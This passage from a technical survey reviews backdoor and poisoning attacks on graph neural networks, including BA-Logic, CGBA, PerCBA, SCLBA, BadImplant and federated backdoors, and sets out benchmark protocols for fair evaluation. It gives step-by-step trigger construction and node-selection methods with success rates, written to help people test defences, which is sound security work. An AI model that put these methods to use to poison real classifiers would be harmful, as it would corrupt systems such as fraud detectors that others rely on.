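| CP-GBA | 96% | 96% | 94% | 92% |

A pool of 20 triggers was enough on Cora, and gains levelled off at five nodes per trigger.

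The reason CP-GBA transfers so well is less clear. Liu and Li credit prompt learning and offer a theorem that a well-trained GNN can produce any output vector, given the right input. Their proof supports only the weaker claim that it can produce every class label, and neither version guarantees that a trigger of a few nodes is enough to produce the desired output.

The ablation is also hard to interpret because clean accuracy on Cora ranges from about 33% to 83%, even though only the surrogate that trains the triggers is supposed to vary. Averages over the same set of victims should not differ that much. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of whether the poisoned nodes are chosen at random or by UGBA's clustering, which anyone reproducing the results would need to resolve.

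### BadImplant

Most backdoor attacks have a single target class. *BadImplant* (Khan, Miah and Bi, 2026) plants several triggers in one graph classifier, each with its own target class. SBA and GTA overwrite part of the original graph to insert a trigger, while BadImplant adds a random subgraph as new nodes and connects it to a random existing node by a single edge.

With three triggers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits converted to graphs, BadImplant's success rates were all above 99.8%, and accuracy fell only from 90.60% to 90.50%. With overwriting, the success rates were 2.50%, 21.90% and 78.12%, and accuracy fell to 18.06%. Khan and colleagues attribute overwriting's poor results to interference between triggers and damage to the original graphs.

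That explanation is doubtful for MNIST. Most of the training graphs were still clean, and the same overwriting method worked on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs converted to graphs, where its success rates were at least 99% and accuracy fell by 0.89 points. The MNIST result may be a failed training run. But overwriting was clearly worse than BadImplant on two Reddit datasets. Accuracy hardly changed, but success rates ranged from 37.36% to 87.00%, compared with at least 96.38% for BadImplant.

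The stated poisoning ratio of 5% understates the total share of training graphs that are poisoned, because it applies separately to each trigger and each class other than that trigger's target. With ten equal classes, three triggers poison 13.5% of the training graphs and ten triggers poison 45%. The attack works with much less poisoning: at a ratio of 1%, or 2.7% of training graphs in total, all three triggers on CIFAR-10 still succeeded more than 99.7% of the time.

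The triggers are not designed to be hard to notice. On CIFAR-10, where graphs average 118 nodes, each trigger has about 24 nodes, with random features and edges between 80% of its node pairs.

### Which attacks an evaluator needs

For node classification, UGBA and DPGBA are both essential. UGBA tests whether a defence can stop an attacker with very few poisoned nodes, and DPGBA tests whether it can find triggers that look like ordinary nodes. A defence that stops only UGBA may depend on UGBA's unusually large features. Both attacks should use the same number of poisoned nodes, ideally with runs at 160 as well as 565 on OGB-arXiv.

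GTA is a useful control because its generator doesn't limit how conspicuous the triggers are. If a defence can't stop GTA, there is little point in testing it against the other two. SBA-Gen takes almost no compute and can expose the weakness of defences that look only for unusual features, but on a large graph it needs hundreds or thousands of poisoned nodes to be a meaningful test.

CP-GBA belongs in the comparison if the victim model uses contrastive or prompt learning, or if robustness is claimed regardless of training method. It is optional for an ordinary supervised GCN. The neighbouring backdoor should be listed with evasion attacks because its attacker can read the model's weights, so ranking it alongside attacks that can only poison data would be misleading.

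For graph classification, SBA is the natural baseline, and the data-poisoning version of GTA, whose triggers vary between graphs, is a stronger test. BadImplant is needed to test a defence that assumes a single target class, for example one that looks for a class that is predicted too often. SBAG is the best test of a defence that searches inputs for inserted subgraphs, because its inputs may not contain any.

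All the poisoning attacks here work only if the attacker can give training examples false labels. If trusted staff check every label, an evaluator should use clean-label attacks instead.

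## Choosing backdoor attacks that keep the true labels

In a clean-label backdoor attack, the attacker adds triggers only to training examples that already belong to the target class, or to unlabelled ones, without changing any labels. At test time, the trigger should still make the model assign examples from other classes to the target class.

### Why a true label makes the attack harder

Owners often protect labels better than the rest of their data. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Ma and Dai, 2026) gives the example of Twitter, where the labels for fake accounts sit in a protected internal system. False labels can also help a defender detect the attack. *Clean-label Backdoor Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (Xu and Picek, 2022) suggests that an owner could use an explanation tool to find the structures typical of each class, then look for graphs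 that lack the structures typical of their labelled class.

Keeping the true labels weakens the attack because training adjusts a model in proportion to its errors. With the usual classification loss, an example pushes up the score of its labelled class with a strength of $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that class. A relabelled node might start at $p = 0.02$ and push with a strength of 0.98, while a correctly labelled node with typical features might already have $p = 0.95$ and push with a strength of only 0.05, so training does little to teach the model the trigger. *A clean-label graph backdoor attack method in node classification task* (2024) also notes that models learn the original features in preference to the trigger.

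Zhang and colleagues tested this on PubMed by restricting GTA, UGBA and DPGBA to labelled nodes of the target class. They also included ERBA, their adaptation of Xu and Picek's random-subgraph attack to node classification. The victim was a GCN:

| Poisoned nodes | ERBA | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22.2% | 38.4% | 71.1% | 64.2% |
| 200 | 22.5% | 38.9% | 71.4% | 64.1% |
| 300 | 23.0% | 38.7% | 71.5% | 64.2% |

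Tripling the budget barely helped. In earlier tests on PubMed, GTA, UGBA and DPGBA had all succeeded about 90% of the time with false labels.

### Measuring how much the trigger matters

To find out whether the models were ignoring the triggers, Zhang and colleagues used GNNExplainer, a tool that identifies the nodes with the most influence on a prediction. Their measure, the important rate of triggers (IRT), is the share of the top $k$ nodes that belong to the trigger. On Cora with $k = 3$, it was 12.3% for ERBA, 21.0% for GTA, 33.8% for DPGBA and 42.4% for UGBA, the same order as their success rates on PubMed. (The printed formula divides by the number of poisoned nodes alone, which could give more than 100%, so the definition in words is the one to follow.)

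A theorem in the paper links this measure to success. Suppose that a node of class $i$ has neighbours typical of its own class, plus trigger nodes typical of the target class $t$. If the trigger makes up a share $\gamma$ of the neighbours, the average input to the node's representation is

$$(1-\gamma)\mu_i + \gamma\mu_t$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\mu_t$ are the centres of the two classes. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the node lies a fifth of the way towards the target class. If the classifier picks the nearest centre, chance variation in the features has to carry the node another 30% of the distance. The probability of such a large deviation falls exponentially as the number of neighbours grows, so a low $\gamma$ makes success unlikely. This argument works only when $\gamma$ is below one half, because above that the node is already closer to the target class. At least one version of the paper leaves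 this condition out.

The theorem doesn't explain why *clean-label* attacks fail. The proof doesn't use the training labels, so the same limit would apply to UGBA with false labels, which succeeds more than 90% of the time. Also, $\gamma$ in the proof is a share of neighbours, which the attacker sets by adding nodes, while the measured IRT depends on what the model has learned. The experiments are better evidence for a link between IRT and attack success, since attacks with a higher IRT also had higher success rates across four graphs.

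### PerCBA

The earliest clean-label attack on node classification covered here comes from Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *PerCBA*. It alters the features of unlabelled nodes:

1. Pick 100 unlabelled nodes that have no edges. If there are too few, pick nodes with little influence on the graph and cut their edges.
2. Set 60 features of each to 1. These features are the trigger.
3. Adjust other features until the model's internal representation of the node resembles that of a target-class node.
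4. Make weaker adjustments of the same kind to all the other unlabelled nodes.

Against a GCN, the attack succeeded 34% of the time on CiteSeer, 60% on Cora, 71% on a reduced version of PubMed and about 90% on two larger graphs. GraphSAGE was more vulnerable, with success rates of 70% to 96%.

It is unclear how the poisoned nodes affect training. A GCN's usual loss covers only labelled nodes, and a node without edges can't influence any of them. But the attack's success rate on Cora rose from zero to about 60% as more nodes were poisoned, so the poison evidently had an effect. The training may have included a loss on unlabelled nodes, though the paper doesn't describe one.

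Yang and colleagues also gave the attacker extensive access, computing the adjustments on the target model itself and then fine-tuning that model on the altered graph. Their stated poisoning rates of under 4% don't count the weaker changes to every other unlabelled node. PerCBA's results therefore shouldn't be ranked alongside those of attackers who never see the target model.

### CGBA

Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Clean-Label Graph Backdoor Attack in the Node Classification Task*, introduced CGBA, which also uses features as its trigger but poisons labelled nodes. (The similarly titled paper from 2024 describes a different attack with the same name.) The attacker trains a GCN surrogate on clean data and gives each node of the target class a score:

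$$\text{score}(v) = -\left(p_t(v) + \beta \deg(v)\right)$$

$p_t(v)$ is the surrogate's probability for the target class. The highest scores go to nodes whose own class gets a low probability from the surrogate, where the training signal $1 - p$ is strong. As in UGBA's score, the degree term is meant to favour nodes with few neighbours. With $\beta = 0.01$, each extra neighbour counts as much as one percentage point of confidence.

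The attacker then finds the 5% of features that matter most to the surrogate's predictions for these nodes, about 72 features on Cora. A small network learns one fixed set of values for these features that raises the surrogate's confidence in the target class. Other loss terms keep each altered node similar to its neighbours and to its original state. At test time, the attacker writes the same values into the target node.

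Xia and colleagues poisoned 2% of the training nodes on Cora and CiteSeer and 1% on PubMed. Against a GCN, CGBA succeeded 98.89% of the time on both Cora and CiteSeer and 96.67% of the time on PubMed. Random feature values on randomly chosen nodes succeeded 61.67% of the time on Cora, 40.56% on CiteSeer and 47.22% on PubMed. With CGBA, clean accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point on Cora and CiteSeer and rose slightly on PubMed.

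Deleting edges between dissimilar nodes hardly affected the attack, and its success rate was still at least 96.59% on all three graphs. According to the paper's text, success rose under this kind of defence on Cora and PubMed, but the table shows small drops.

These results probably overstate the effect of the poisoning. CGBA trains its trigger to raise the target-class score on a clean surrogate model, so the trigger might also work on a clean victim model, as in an evasion attack. Xia and colleagues don't report testing this. They also put 70% of all nodes in the training set. On PubMed that is about 13,800 nodes, compared with the 60 labels Kipf and Welling used. This gave the attacker far more target-class nodes to choose from than a sparsely labelled graph would.

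### How BA-Logic selects nodes and trains triggers

BA-Logic, the attack that Zhang, Ma and Dai built on their analysis of trigger importance, attaches new nodes and leaves existing features alone. It also looks for uncertain nodes in the target class, but uses a different score:

$$U(v) = \left(1 - p_t(v)\right) - \sum_{c} p_c(v) \log p_c(v)$$

The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the surrogate's probabilities, which is highest when the model considers every class equally likely. The table applies this score and CGBA's, without its degree term, to three target-class nodes:

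| Probabilities (target class, two others) | BA-Logic score | CGBA score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.49 | −0.90 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 1.69 | −0.40 |
| 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 1.34 | −0.05 |

Neither method would choose the typical node in the top row. CGBA would choose the node that the model confidently misclassifies, while BA-Logic would choose the one whose class the model is unsure about. Zhang and colleagues reason that when a node has no clear pattern of its own, the trigger is the most consistent sign of the target class.

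A generator then designs a trigger of three nodes for each poisoned node. It minimises

$$\sum_{v} \ell\left(f_{\theta^*}(v + g_v), y_t\right) + L_U + \beta L_A$$

where $\theta^*$ are the weights of a surrogate trained on the poisoned graph with its true labels. The first term is low when triggered nodes land in the target class. $L_U$ rewards similarity between linked nodes, as in UGBA. The new part is $L_A$, which rewards triggers that matter more to the prediction than the clean nodes nearby:

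$$L_A = \sum_{v} \max\left(0,\ T - \left(\sum_{j \in g_v} S_j - \sum_{j \in N(v)} S_j\right)\right)$$

$S_j$ is the size of the gradient of $v$'s target-class score with respect to node $j$'s features, so it measures how strongly a small change to those features would alter the score. $N(v)$ contains the clean nodes that influence $v$. On Cora, the required margin $T$ is 32. If the trigger's gradient sizes add up to 40 and the clean nodes' to 15, the gap is 25 and the loss is $32 - 25 = 7$. The loss is zero once the gap reaches 32, because otherwise the generator could keep increasing the gradients until the model became useless.

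The attacker uses gradients here because GNNExplainer would need a separate optimisation for every node. Training alternates between the surrogate and the generator, as in UGBA.

It is not obvious how the generator makes its triggers more important. In a GCN without ReLU, $S_j$ depends only on the edges and the weights, so changing the trigger's features would not directly affect it. The generator must therefore act through the trigger's internal edges, the units that ReLU switches on or off, or the surrogate's later training. But the loss clearly helps in practice. Removing it greatly reduced attack success on PubMed and OGB-arXiv, and GNNExplainer, which was not used to train the triggers, rated most of BA-Logic's triggers as highly important.

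### What BA-Logic achieved

Zhang and colleagues poisoned 100 nodes on Cora and PubMed and 200 on Flickr and OGB-arXiv. The table gives success rates against a GCN. ECGBA is an earlier clean-label attack whose trigger is a single node.

| Attack | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGB-arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERBA | 18.22% | 22.18% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| ECGBA | 34.77% | 37.46% | 39.47% | 25.56% |
| GTA, true labels | 32.45% | 38.84% | 48.12% | 37.16% |
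| DPGBA, true labels | 59.55% | 64.19% | 69.66% | 58.96% |
| UGBA, true labels | 68.32% | 71.24% | 66.49% | 69.71% |
| BA-Logic | 98.52% | 96.75% | 99.98% | 98.04% |

Against GAT and GIN, BA-Logic succeeded at least 94.88% of the time. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.4 points. The attack also succeeded more than 93% of the time on four heterophilous graphs. On a product graph with 2.4 million nodes, it succeeded 84% to 87% of the time after less than half an hour of training.

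The poisoning budget on Cora was large relative to the training graph. With half the nodes held out for testing, that graph had 1,354 nodes, or about 193 per class on average. Poisoning 100 nodes of one class therefore affected roughly half of an average class, and the triggers added 300 new nodes. Kipf and Welling's standard split has only 20 labelled nodes per class, so the attack couldn't use its full budget of 100 nodes there.

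Results with fewer poisoned nodes are more informative. On Cora, BA-Logic succeeded 65.16% of the time with 10 poisoned nodes, 87.13% with 20 and 96.05% with 50. With the same numbers of poisoned nodes, UGBA with true labels succeeded 15.29%, 51.26% and 63.23% of the time. BA-Logic's advantage therefore doesn't depend on poisoning a huge number of nodes, although the attacker still chose them from a larger pool of labelled nodes than the standard split provides.

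Node selection accounts for little of BA-Logic's advantage. When Zhang and colleagues used BA-Logic's chosen nodes in the other attacks, ECGBA improved from about 35% to 57% on Cora, averaged over three architectures, but UGBA stayed at about 68% to 69%. BA-Logic's strength must therefore come mostly from its triggers, so it needs testing on a clean model as much as CGBA does. Its success falls steeply at small budgets, though, which suggests that ordinary evasion isn't the whole explanation.

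### BA-Logic under defences

Four existing defences barely weakened BA-Logic on OGB-arXiv. One of them, RIGBD, randomly drops edges to find nodes whose predictions change.

| Defence | DPGBA, true labels | UGBA, true labels | BA-Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge pruning | 17.43% | 62.31% | 96.75% |
| RobustGCN | 29.65% | 44.46% | 97.03% |
| GNNGuard | 43.77% | 40.08% | 95.37% |
| RIGBD | 0.01% | 0.19% | 93.23% |

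RIGBD's failure against BA-Logic must be partly due to something specific to BA-Logic's triggers or chosen nodes. The paper's explanation is that a clean-label node still belongs to the target class after losing its trigger, so its prediction doesn't change. But this is also true of UGBA and DPGBA with true labels, and RIGBD stopped both almost completely.

Zhang and colleagues then designed four defences against their own attack, BA-Logic, mostly to stop the model from relying too heavily on a few neighbours. The attack still succeeded 80% to 92% of the time on OGB-arXiv. The defences also reduced accuracy on clean nodes, from about 66% to between 60% and 62% on OGB-arXiv and from about 86% to between 66% and 69% on PubMed.

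An evaluator testing a defence against clean-label backdoors should run BA-Logic, because dirty-label attacks converted to keep the true labels are weak substitutes. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026), which introduces the PRAETORIAN defence, reports finding no public code for the purpose-built clean-label attacks it cites, so it tests versions of UGBA and DPGBA with true labels instead. These succeeded at most 18.1% of the time against PRAETORIAN. That is weak evidence of how well PRAETORIAN would work against BA-Logic, which was far stronger than either attack even without a defence. CGBA is a useful addition if the attacker can edit the target's own features, but the BA-Logic experiments don't include it.

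### Clean-label attacks on whole graphs

For graph classification, Xu and Picek found that a random trigger was enough for a successful attack. They generated one random subgraph, with a fifth as many nodes as the average graph and edges between about 80% of its node pairs, and inserted it into target-class graphs at a poisoning rate of 10%. Against a GCN, the attack succeeded 87.83% of the time on MUTAG, a set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, and 98.47% on NCI1, a set of compounds screened against cancer cells. They correctly counted only test graphs from the other class, since target-class graphs would inflate the rate. But MUTAG has only 188 graphs, about 38 of them in the test set, so a single graph can change the result by several points.

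Sun and Dai (2025), in *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced SCLBA, a clean-label counterpart to SBAG that also uses a naturally occurring type of node as its trigger:

1. In every training graph outside the target class, compute each node's degree centrality, $d/(n-1)$, where $d$ is its number of neighbours and $n$ is the number of nodes in the graph.
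2. Add up these values for each type of node and choose the type with the lowest total.
3. In a random sample of target-class graphs, turn one to three nodes into this type, without changing edges or labels.
4. Do the same to test graphs to activate the backdoor.

Step 2 uses a total instead of an average, so it favours types that are rare outside the target class. Few clean examples then contradict the link between the trigger and the target class.

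The table shows success rates against a GCN. Mutagenicity and BZR_MD are sets of molecules, and each graph in TWITTER represents the words in a tweet.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | 1% poisoned, one node | 3% poisoned, one node | 3% poisoned, three nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 97.85% | 97.80% | 98.20% | 100% |
| NCI1 | 64.60% | 74.01% | 96.13% | 99.56% |
| Mutagenicity | 74.42% | 75.51% | 91.16% | 99.65% |
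| BZR_MD | 73.55% | 71.61% | 86.45% | 99.68% |
| TWITTER | 65.09% | 98.69% | 98.92% | 99.98% |

The paper's main claim is an attack success rate near 99% with less than 3% of training graphs poisoned. Reaching that rate on all five datasets required poisoning 3% of the graphs and using three trigger nodes. Graphs in TWITTER have only four nodes on average, so replacing three of them changes most of the graph, which makes the single-node result more meaningful for that dataset.

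Zhang and colleagues also extended BA-Logic to whole graphs and reported success rates of 92.17% on MUTAG, 96.19% on NCI1 and 89.67% on PROTEINS, compared with 88.51%, 94.01% and 67.59% for SCLBA. This comparison needs checking because four results for two other attacks in the same table are identical to results for different attacks on a different task, and BA-Logic's clean accuracy on NCI1 is 62.08% in one table and 80.39% in another.

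### Why whole graphs look easier to attack

A random subgraph worked as a trigger on NCI1, but ERBA, which adapts the method to nodes, almost never succeeded on Flickr or OGB-arXiv. Xu and Picek suggest that a GNN identifies a class of graphs by certain structures and learns the trigger as another of them. Their NCI1 trigger is distinctively dense, with about 6 nodes and 12 edges, while a whole molecule averages 30 nodes and 32 edges. A pattern that occurs only in target-class graphs reliably indicates that class, even when the labels are true.

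Part of the difference comes from the test conditions. When Sun and Dai re-ran the random-subgraph attack with 3% of the graphs poisoned, it succeeded only 57.59% of the time on NCI1. They attribute the low success rate to the trigger's lack of node features, but the smaller share of poisoned graphs may matter just as much.

Weak classifiers also make these attacks look better. All five of Sun and Dai's datasets have two classes, so a clean model with 65% accuracy puts 35% of graphs in the wrong class without any attack. In their re-run, the random subgraph succeeded 42% to 58% of the time on the four datasets where the clean model was inaccurate, but only 19.64% on AIDS, where accuracy was 97.85%. A weak model may also be easier to poison, because its larger errors on correctly labelled graphs strengthen the training signal to learn the trigger.

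This can't explain why SCLBA succeeded on AIDS against an accurate model with one trigger node and 1% poisoning. Using a trigger that is rare outside the target class seems to matter more. For graph classification, an evaluator should therefore start with SCLBA and a single trigger node, and report how often a clean model assigns the same triggered graphs to the target class.

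## Setting up a fair comparison

A fair comparison requires researchers to choose the following before running any attack: the dataset, the split into training and test nodes, the victim model and its tuning, the surrogate model, the target nodes, the attack budget and the number of repetitions.

For attacks on chosen nodes, the best protocol to copy is the one Ngo and colleagues published in May 2026, whose code goes by the name GAB:

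1. Divide the nodes at random into 10% for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. Do this five times.
2. For each division, train the victim model on the clean graph with every combination of settings in a fixed list, and keep the combination with the best validation accuracy.
3. Train the chosen model three times from different starting weights.
4. From the test nodes that the model classifies correctly, pick 50 targets.
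5. For each target, attack the clean graph, test the trained model on the altered graph, then retrain the model on that graph and test it again. Restore the clean graph before moving to the next target.
6. Average the misclassification rates.

Each rate on the five smaller graphs is therefore calculated from 5 × 3 × 50 = 750 outcomes. For example, Nettack's rate of 33.47% against a retrained GCN on Cora corresponds to 251 misclassified targets out of 750.

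The printed pseudocode differs from this procedure in two places. One line records a success when the prediction is still *correct*, and another passes the test nodes to the training function during tuning. Both are probably misprints, and a new implementation shouldn't copy them.

The protocol is designed for targeted attacks on edges, with some extra tests on features, but most of its rules would also apply to label flips, backdoors and untargeted attacks.

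### The dataset

The sizes below come from Ngo and colleagues, except those of Flickr, Reddit and AMiner, which come from *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of evasion attacks.

| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Classes | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,069 | 7 | How an attack compares with almost all earlier ones | Scaling, or much about well-connected nodes |
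| CiteSeer | 3,327 | 3,668 | 6 | Whether a Cora result holds on a sparser graph | Anything far from citation data |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,325 | 3 | Which attacks become slow | Small backdoor effects, since failed backdoors still score about 22% |
| Chameleon | 2,277 | 36,101 | 5 | Whether a method depends on homophily | Behaviour on heterophilous graphs in general |
| Squirrel | 5,201 | 217,073 | 5 | The same, on a denser graph | The same, since both graphs link Wikipedia pages |
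| Flickr | 89,250 | 449,878 | 7 | Backdoors on a medium-sized graph | Effects on an accurate model, since clean accuracy is about 46% |
| OGB-arXiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 40 | Whether an attack scales | How the slower attacks would rank |
| Reddit | 232,965 | 11,606,919 | 41 | Attacks on nodes with about 100 neighbours on average | The effect of sparse connections |
| AMiner | 659,574 | 2,878,577 | 18 | Scaling on a large academic graph | Performance on graphs with millions of nodes |

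The 22% for PubMed and the 46% for Flickr come from Dai and colleagues' UGBA experiments. On Flickr, failed backdoors scored 0%, so the same success rate can mean different things on the two graphs.

Papers that name the same dataset don't always use the same graph. Dai and colleagues list 899,756 edges for Flickr, exactly twice the figure in the table, so one count almost certainly includes each edge twice. A budget of 5% of edges would allow 44,988 changes under the larger count and 22,494 under the smaller. For CiteSeer, Ngo and colleagues list more nodes than Zheng and colleagues (3,327 against 3,191) but fewer edges (3,668 against 4,172). The edge count from Ngo and colleagues may come from a version without the graph's disconnected pieces.

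Versions of the same dataset can also have different features. Zheng and colleagues' version of Cora has 302 numerical features instead of the usual 1,433 word indicators, so an attack that adds and deletes words would have to be modified to run on it. Publishing the processed graph avoids these problems.

Cora, PubMed, one heterophilous graph and OGB-arXiv are a reasonable minimum for a general claim about node classification. Adding CiteSeer takes little extra work, but similar results on Cora, PubMed and CiteSeer are weaker evidence than they seem because all three are citation graphs.

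### The split

The data split determines how many labels the victim model is trained on. On Cora, Kipf and Welling's standard split has 140 training labels, a 10% split has about 271, and the 60% split in the Graph Robustness Benchmark has about 1,600. Results from all three would appear under the name "Cora", although more labels usually make the model more accurate and give a clean-label attacker more nodes to choose from.

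Ngo and colleagues use the transductive setting, which suits poisoning attacks. But their evasion results need more caution, because a defence can look robust by memorising the clean test nodes.

Every attack and victim should use the same five splits. Otherwise, one attack may face an easier set of training labels than another.

### The victim model and its tuning

Tuning took up most of the computation in GAB. By the paper's count, 354,501 of the 453,461 training runs went into choosing settings and 98,960 into the attacks. For a GCN, Ngo and colleagues tried 2,187 combinations of the number of layers, the learning rate and several other settings on each split.

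Tuning changed the results considerably, but not always in the same direction. When Ngo and colleagues used tuned models instead of fixed settings, SGA's misclassification rate against GIN after retraining rose by an average of 15.27 points on Cora and CiteSeer. On PubMed, tuning lowered Nettack's rate against GraphSAGE by an average of 12.45 points.

On a GCN, retraining raised PGD's rate on Cora by an average of 11.23 points but never changed Nettack's by more than 3.5 points on any of the three homophilous graphs. A test with untuned models would therefore have exaggerated Nettack's advantage over PGD on Cora.

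Across all attacks and budgets, the average size of the change was 5.19 points. The individual changes range from −18.53 to +20.80 in the table, but from −16.40 to +19.07 in the text. It isn't clear whether the surrogates also went back to fixed settings in this comparison. If they did, part of the change comes from the attacker's side.

Ngo and colleagues choose hyperparameters on the clean graph and reuse them for retraining, but a real owner could tune only on the poisoned graph. This difference hardly matters when an attacker changes five edges around one node, but it could matter a lot when the attacker changes 5% of all edges. Evaluations of untargeted attacks should therefore tune the owner's model on the poisoned graph.

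Defences also need equal tuning, but in GAB their tuning was unequal. GAB lists 4,374 combinations of settings for GRAND, 27 for GCORN and six for GCN-Jaccard. Some defences have more settings to adjust, but the ranking may still partly reflect how thoroughly each defence was tuned. Testing the same number of random combinations for each defence would be fairer and take less compute.

### The surrogate

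Each attack in GAB keeps the same surrogate architecture for every victim model. This matches a setting where the attacker doesn't know which architecture the owner will choose.

Ngo and colleagues also tune the surrogates, because a real attacker would want a good one. They write that surrogates and victims share a list of settings, but the GCN surrogate had only 243 combinations, while the victim had 2,187. The surrogate's list leaves out the choice between summing, averaging and taking the maximum over neighbours.

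Since attacks often transfer poorly, at least one victim should have a different architecture from the surrogate.

### Target nodes

The older practice, which began with Nettack, is to attack 40 correctly classified nodes, chosen without regard to node degree. Ten have the highest classification margins, ten have the lowest, and 20 are picked at random.

GAB's 50 targets are five groups of ten: the highest degrees, the lowest degrees, the highest margins, the lowest margins and a random sample. Choosing targets this way lowered misclassification rates by 9.80 points on average, with drops of about 7 points on Cora and CiteSeer and 15 on PubMed. PGD's misclassification rate against a GCN on PubMed, with three changed edges per target, fell by 26.57 points after retraining.

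High-degree nodes, with misclassification rates of only 5% to 28% on undefended models, explain most of this. The table gives average rates by degree for Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD across four architectures, without retraining:

| Target's neighbours | Cora | CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% |
| 3 | 79% | 71% |
| 5 | 61% | 47% |
| 10 | 31% | 35% |
| 15 | 18% | 1% |

The decline isn't perfectly smooth. On Cora, the rate rose from 29% at nine neighbours to 47% at twelve, where the standard deviation was 41 points. Attacks on features also succeeded less often on high-degree nodes, averaging 11.92%, compared with 94.85% on low-degree ones.

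The new selection also has a limitation. The ten highest-degree nodes make up a fifth of the 50 targets but less than 0.4% of Cora, so the average over all targets doesn't estimate the share of nodes whose predictions an attacker could flip. Only the random group can be used to estimate that share, and it has few nodes. A report is most informative if it gives results for each of the five groups separately and includes more random targets.

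Restricting targets to correctly classified nodes can also make a useless model look robust. GNNGuard deleted every edge in Chameleon, so no edge attack could change its predictions, and its misclassification rate was 0.00% at every budget. Benchmarks need to report clean accuracy beside the attack results, or a model that has stopped using the graph may rank first.

### Budget and repetitions

Ngo and colleagues report separate results for budgets of one to five changed edges per target. This is better than reporting a single figure because the ranking of attacks changes with the budget.

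They repeat most tests 15 times. On OGB-arXiv, with only three runs, each rate rests on 150 outcomes instead of 750.

According to Ngo and colleagues, none of the original papers on the six optimised attacks followed all these rules. The Nettack experiments used only one type of GNN as the victim and reported no standard deviations. The evaluation code for FGA wasn't released. The PR-BCD experiments kept the victims' settings fixed and didn't compare the attack with Nettack or FGA, even on small graphs. The GOttack experiments also used fixed settings and didn't vary the splits.

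### The Graph Robustness Benchmark

For the Graph Robustness Benchmark, Zheng and colleagues tested seven undefended architectures, twelve evasion attacks and five defences in the inductive setting. Seven of the attacks change existing edges or features, and five add fake nodes. The attacker knows the graph and the training labels but not the model or its defence.

To split the graph, Zheng and colleagues rank nodes by degree and exclude the top and bottom 5% from testing. They divide the rest into three equal bands and draw test nodes amounting to 10% of the graph from each. They use the remaining nodes for training (60% of the graph) and validation (10%). They label nodes with few neighbours "easy" because these are easy to attack.

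On AMiner, the fake-node attack TDGIA had these effects on an undefended GAT:

| Test nodes | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (lowest degrees) | 59.88% | 42.40% | 17.48 points |
| Medium | 68.41% | 62.47% | 5.94 points |
| Hard (highest degrees) | 75.76% | 75.03% | 0.73 points |

This agrees with the later results on poisoning, although the benchmark leaves out the extreme degrees that Ngo and colleagues deliberately include.

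The leaderboard gives extra weight to the worst cases. For each model, it sorts the accuracies from lowest to highest and gives the one in position $i$ the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1/i^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} 1/j^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of results. With five attacks and one test without an attack, the lowest accuracy gets 67% of the weight. The undefended GAT on AMiner had a plain average of 64.46% and a weighted score of 59.37%, because TDGIA hurt it far more than the other attacks did. The weighting makes it harder for a defence to climb the ranking by beating many weak attacks, but the score changes whenever someone adds a strong one.

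No architecture performed best on all five datasets. Two general methods, layer normalisation (which rescales each node's data inside the network) and adversarial training, beat the defences designed for graphs. Both are useful baselines for later comparisons.

The benchmark's software can run poisoning attacks, but its published rankings don't include any. The rankings also leave out backdoors, targeted attacks on individual nodes, and a comparison of homophilous and heterophilous graphs. A high rank is therefore not evidence that a model resists corrupted training data.

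### Backdoors in federated training

In federated training, several parties, called clients, train a shared model. Each client trains on its own data and sends only the updated weights to a server, which averages them. *Bkd-FedGNN* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2025) tested backdoors in this setting with 1,725 configurations, each run five times. The configurations covered seven datasets for node classification, six for graph classification, and the models GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE.

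Liu and colleagues use five clients, one of which is malicious by default. The malicious client attaches triggers to 10% of its own examples and relabels those examples as the target class. Attack success is measured separately on malicious clients and on honest ones, which acquire the backdoor through the shared weights.

With a GCN, most attacks on node classification succeeded more than 90% of the time on the malicious client's data. The best attack on graph classification reached 82.24%. The attacks also affected honest clients, with reported success rates of 24.52% for node classification and 61.86% for graph classification. These two rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often a clean model would choose the target class for the same inputs.

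The effect of each factor on attack success often depended on the task and the model:

| Change | Node classification | Graph classification |
|---|---|---|
| More poisoned examples | Slightly lower | Higher |
| Larger trigger | Higher for GCN, lower for GAT and GraphSAGE | Higher |
| More malicious clients | Higher for GCN and GAT, lower for GraphSAGE | Higher for GAT and GraphSAGE, lower for GCN |
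| Attack starts later in training | Lower | Lower |
| More nodes shared between clients | Higher | Not applicable |
| Trigger designed for each input | Higher on most models | Lower |
| Trigger at an important node instead of a random one | Higher | Higher for GCN, lower for GAT and GraphSAGE |
| Clients' data differ more | Lower | Lower for GCN, higher for GAT and GraphSAGE |

The paper's list of takeaways is less reliable than these detailed results. Two of the takeaways, that more poisoning raises attack success and that differing data makes the system more vulnerable, contradict the paper's findings for node classification.

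Liu and colleagues also tried several server-side defences, such as taking the median of the clients' weights, against a random-subgraph trigger, but none reliably stopped the attack.

Bkd-FedGNN tests federated training, so it can't replace a benchmark of ordinary, centralised training. Averaging the malicious client's model with those of honest clients can weaken a backdoor, and the malicious client controls its whole local dataset. The tests also omit DPGBA and clean-label attacks.

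### Backdoors in centrally trained node classifiers

No common benchmark seems to exist for backdoors in node classifiers that one owner trains on one graph. Many papers instead borrow from the protocol that Dai and colleagues used for UGBA:

1. Remove a random 20% of the nodes. Half become targets for triggers, and the other half measure clean accuracy.
2. Train on the remaining 80%, with 10% of nodes labelled and another 10% for validation.
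3. Use a two-layer GCN as the surrogate for every backdoor attack, and tune each attack on the validation nodes.
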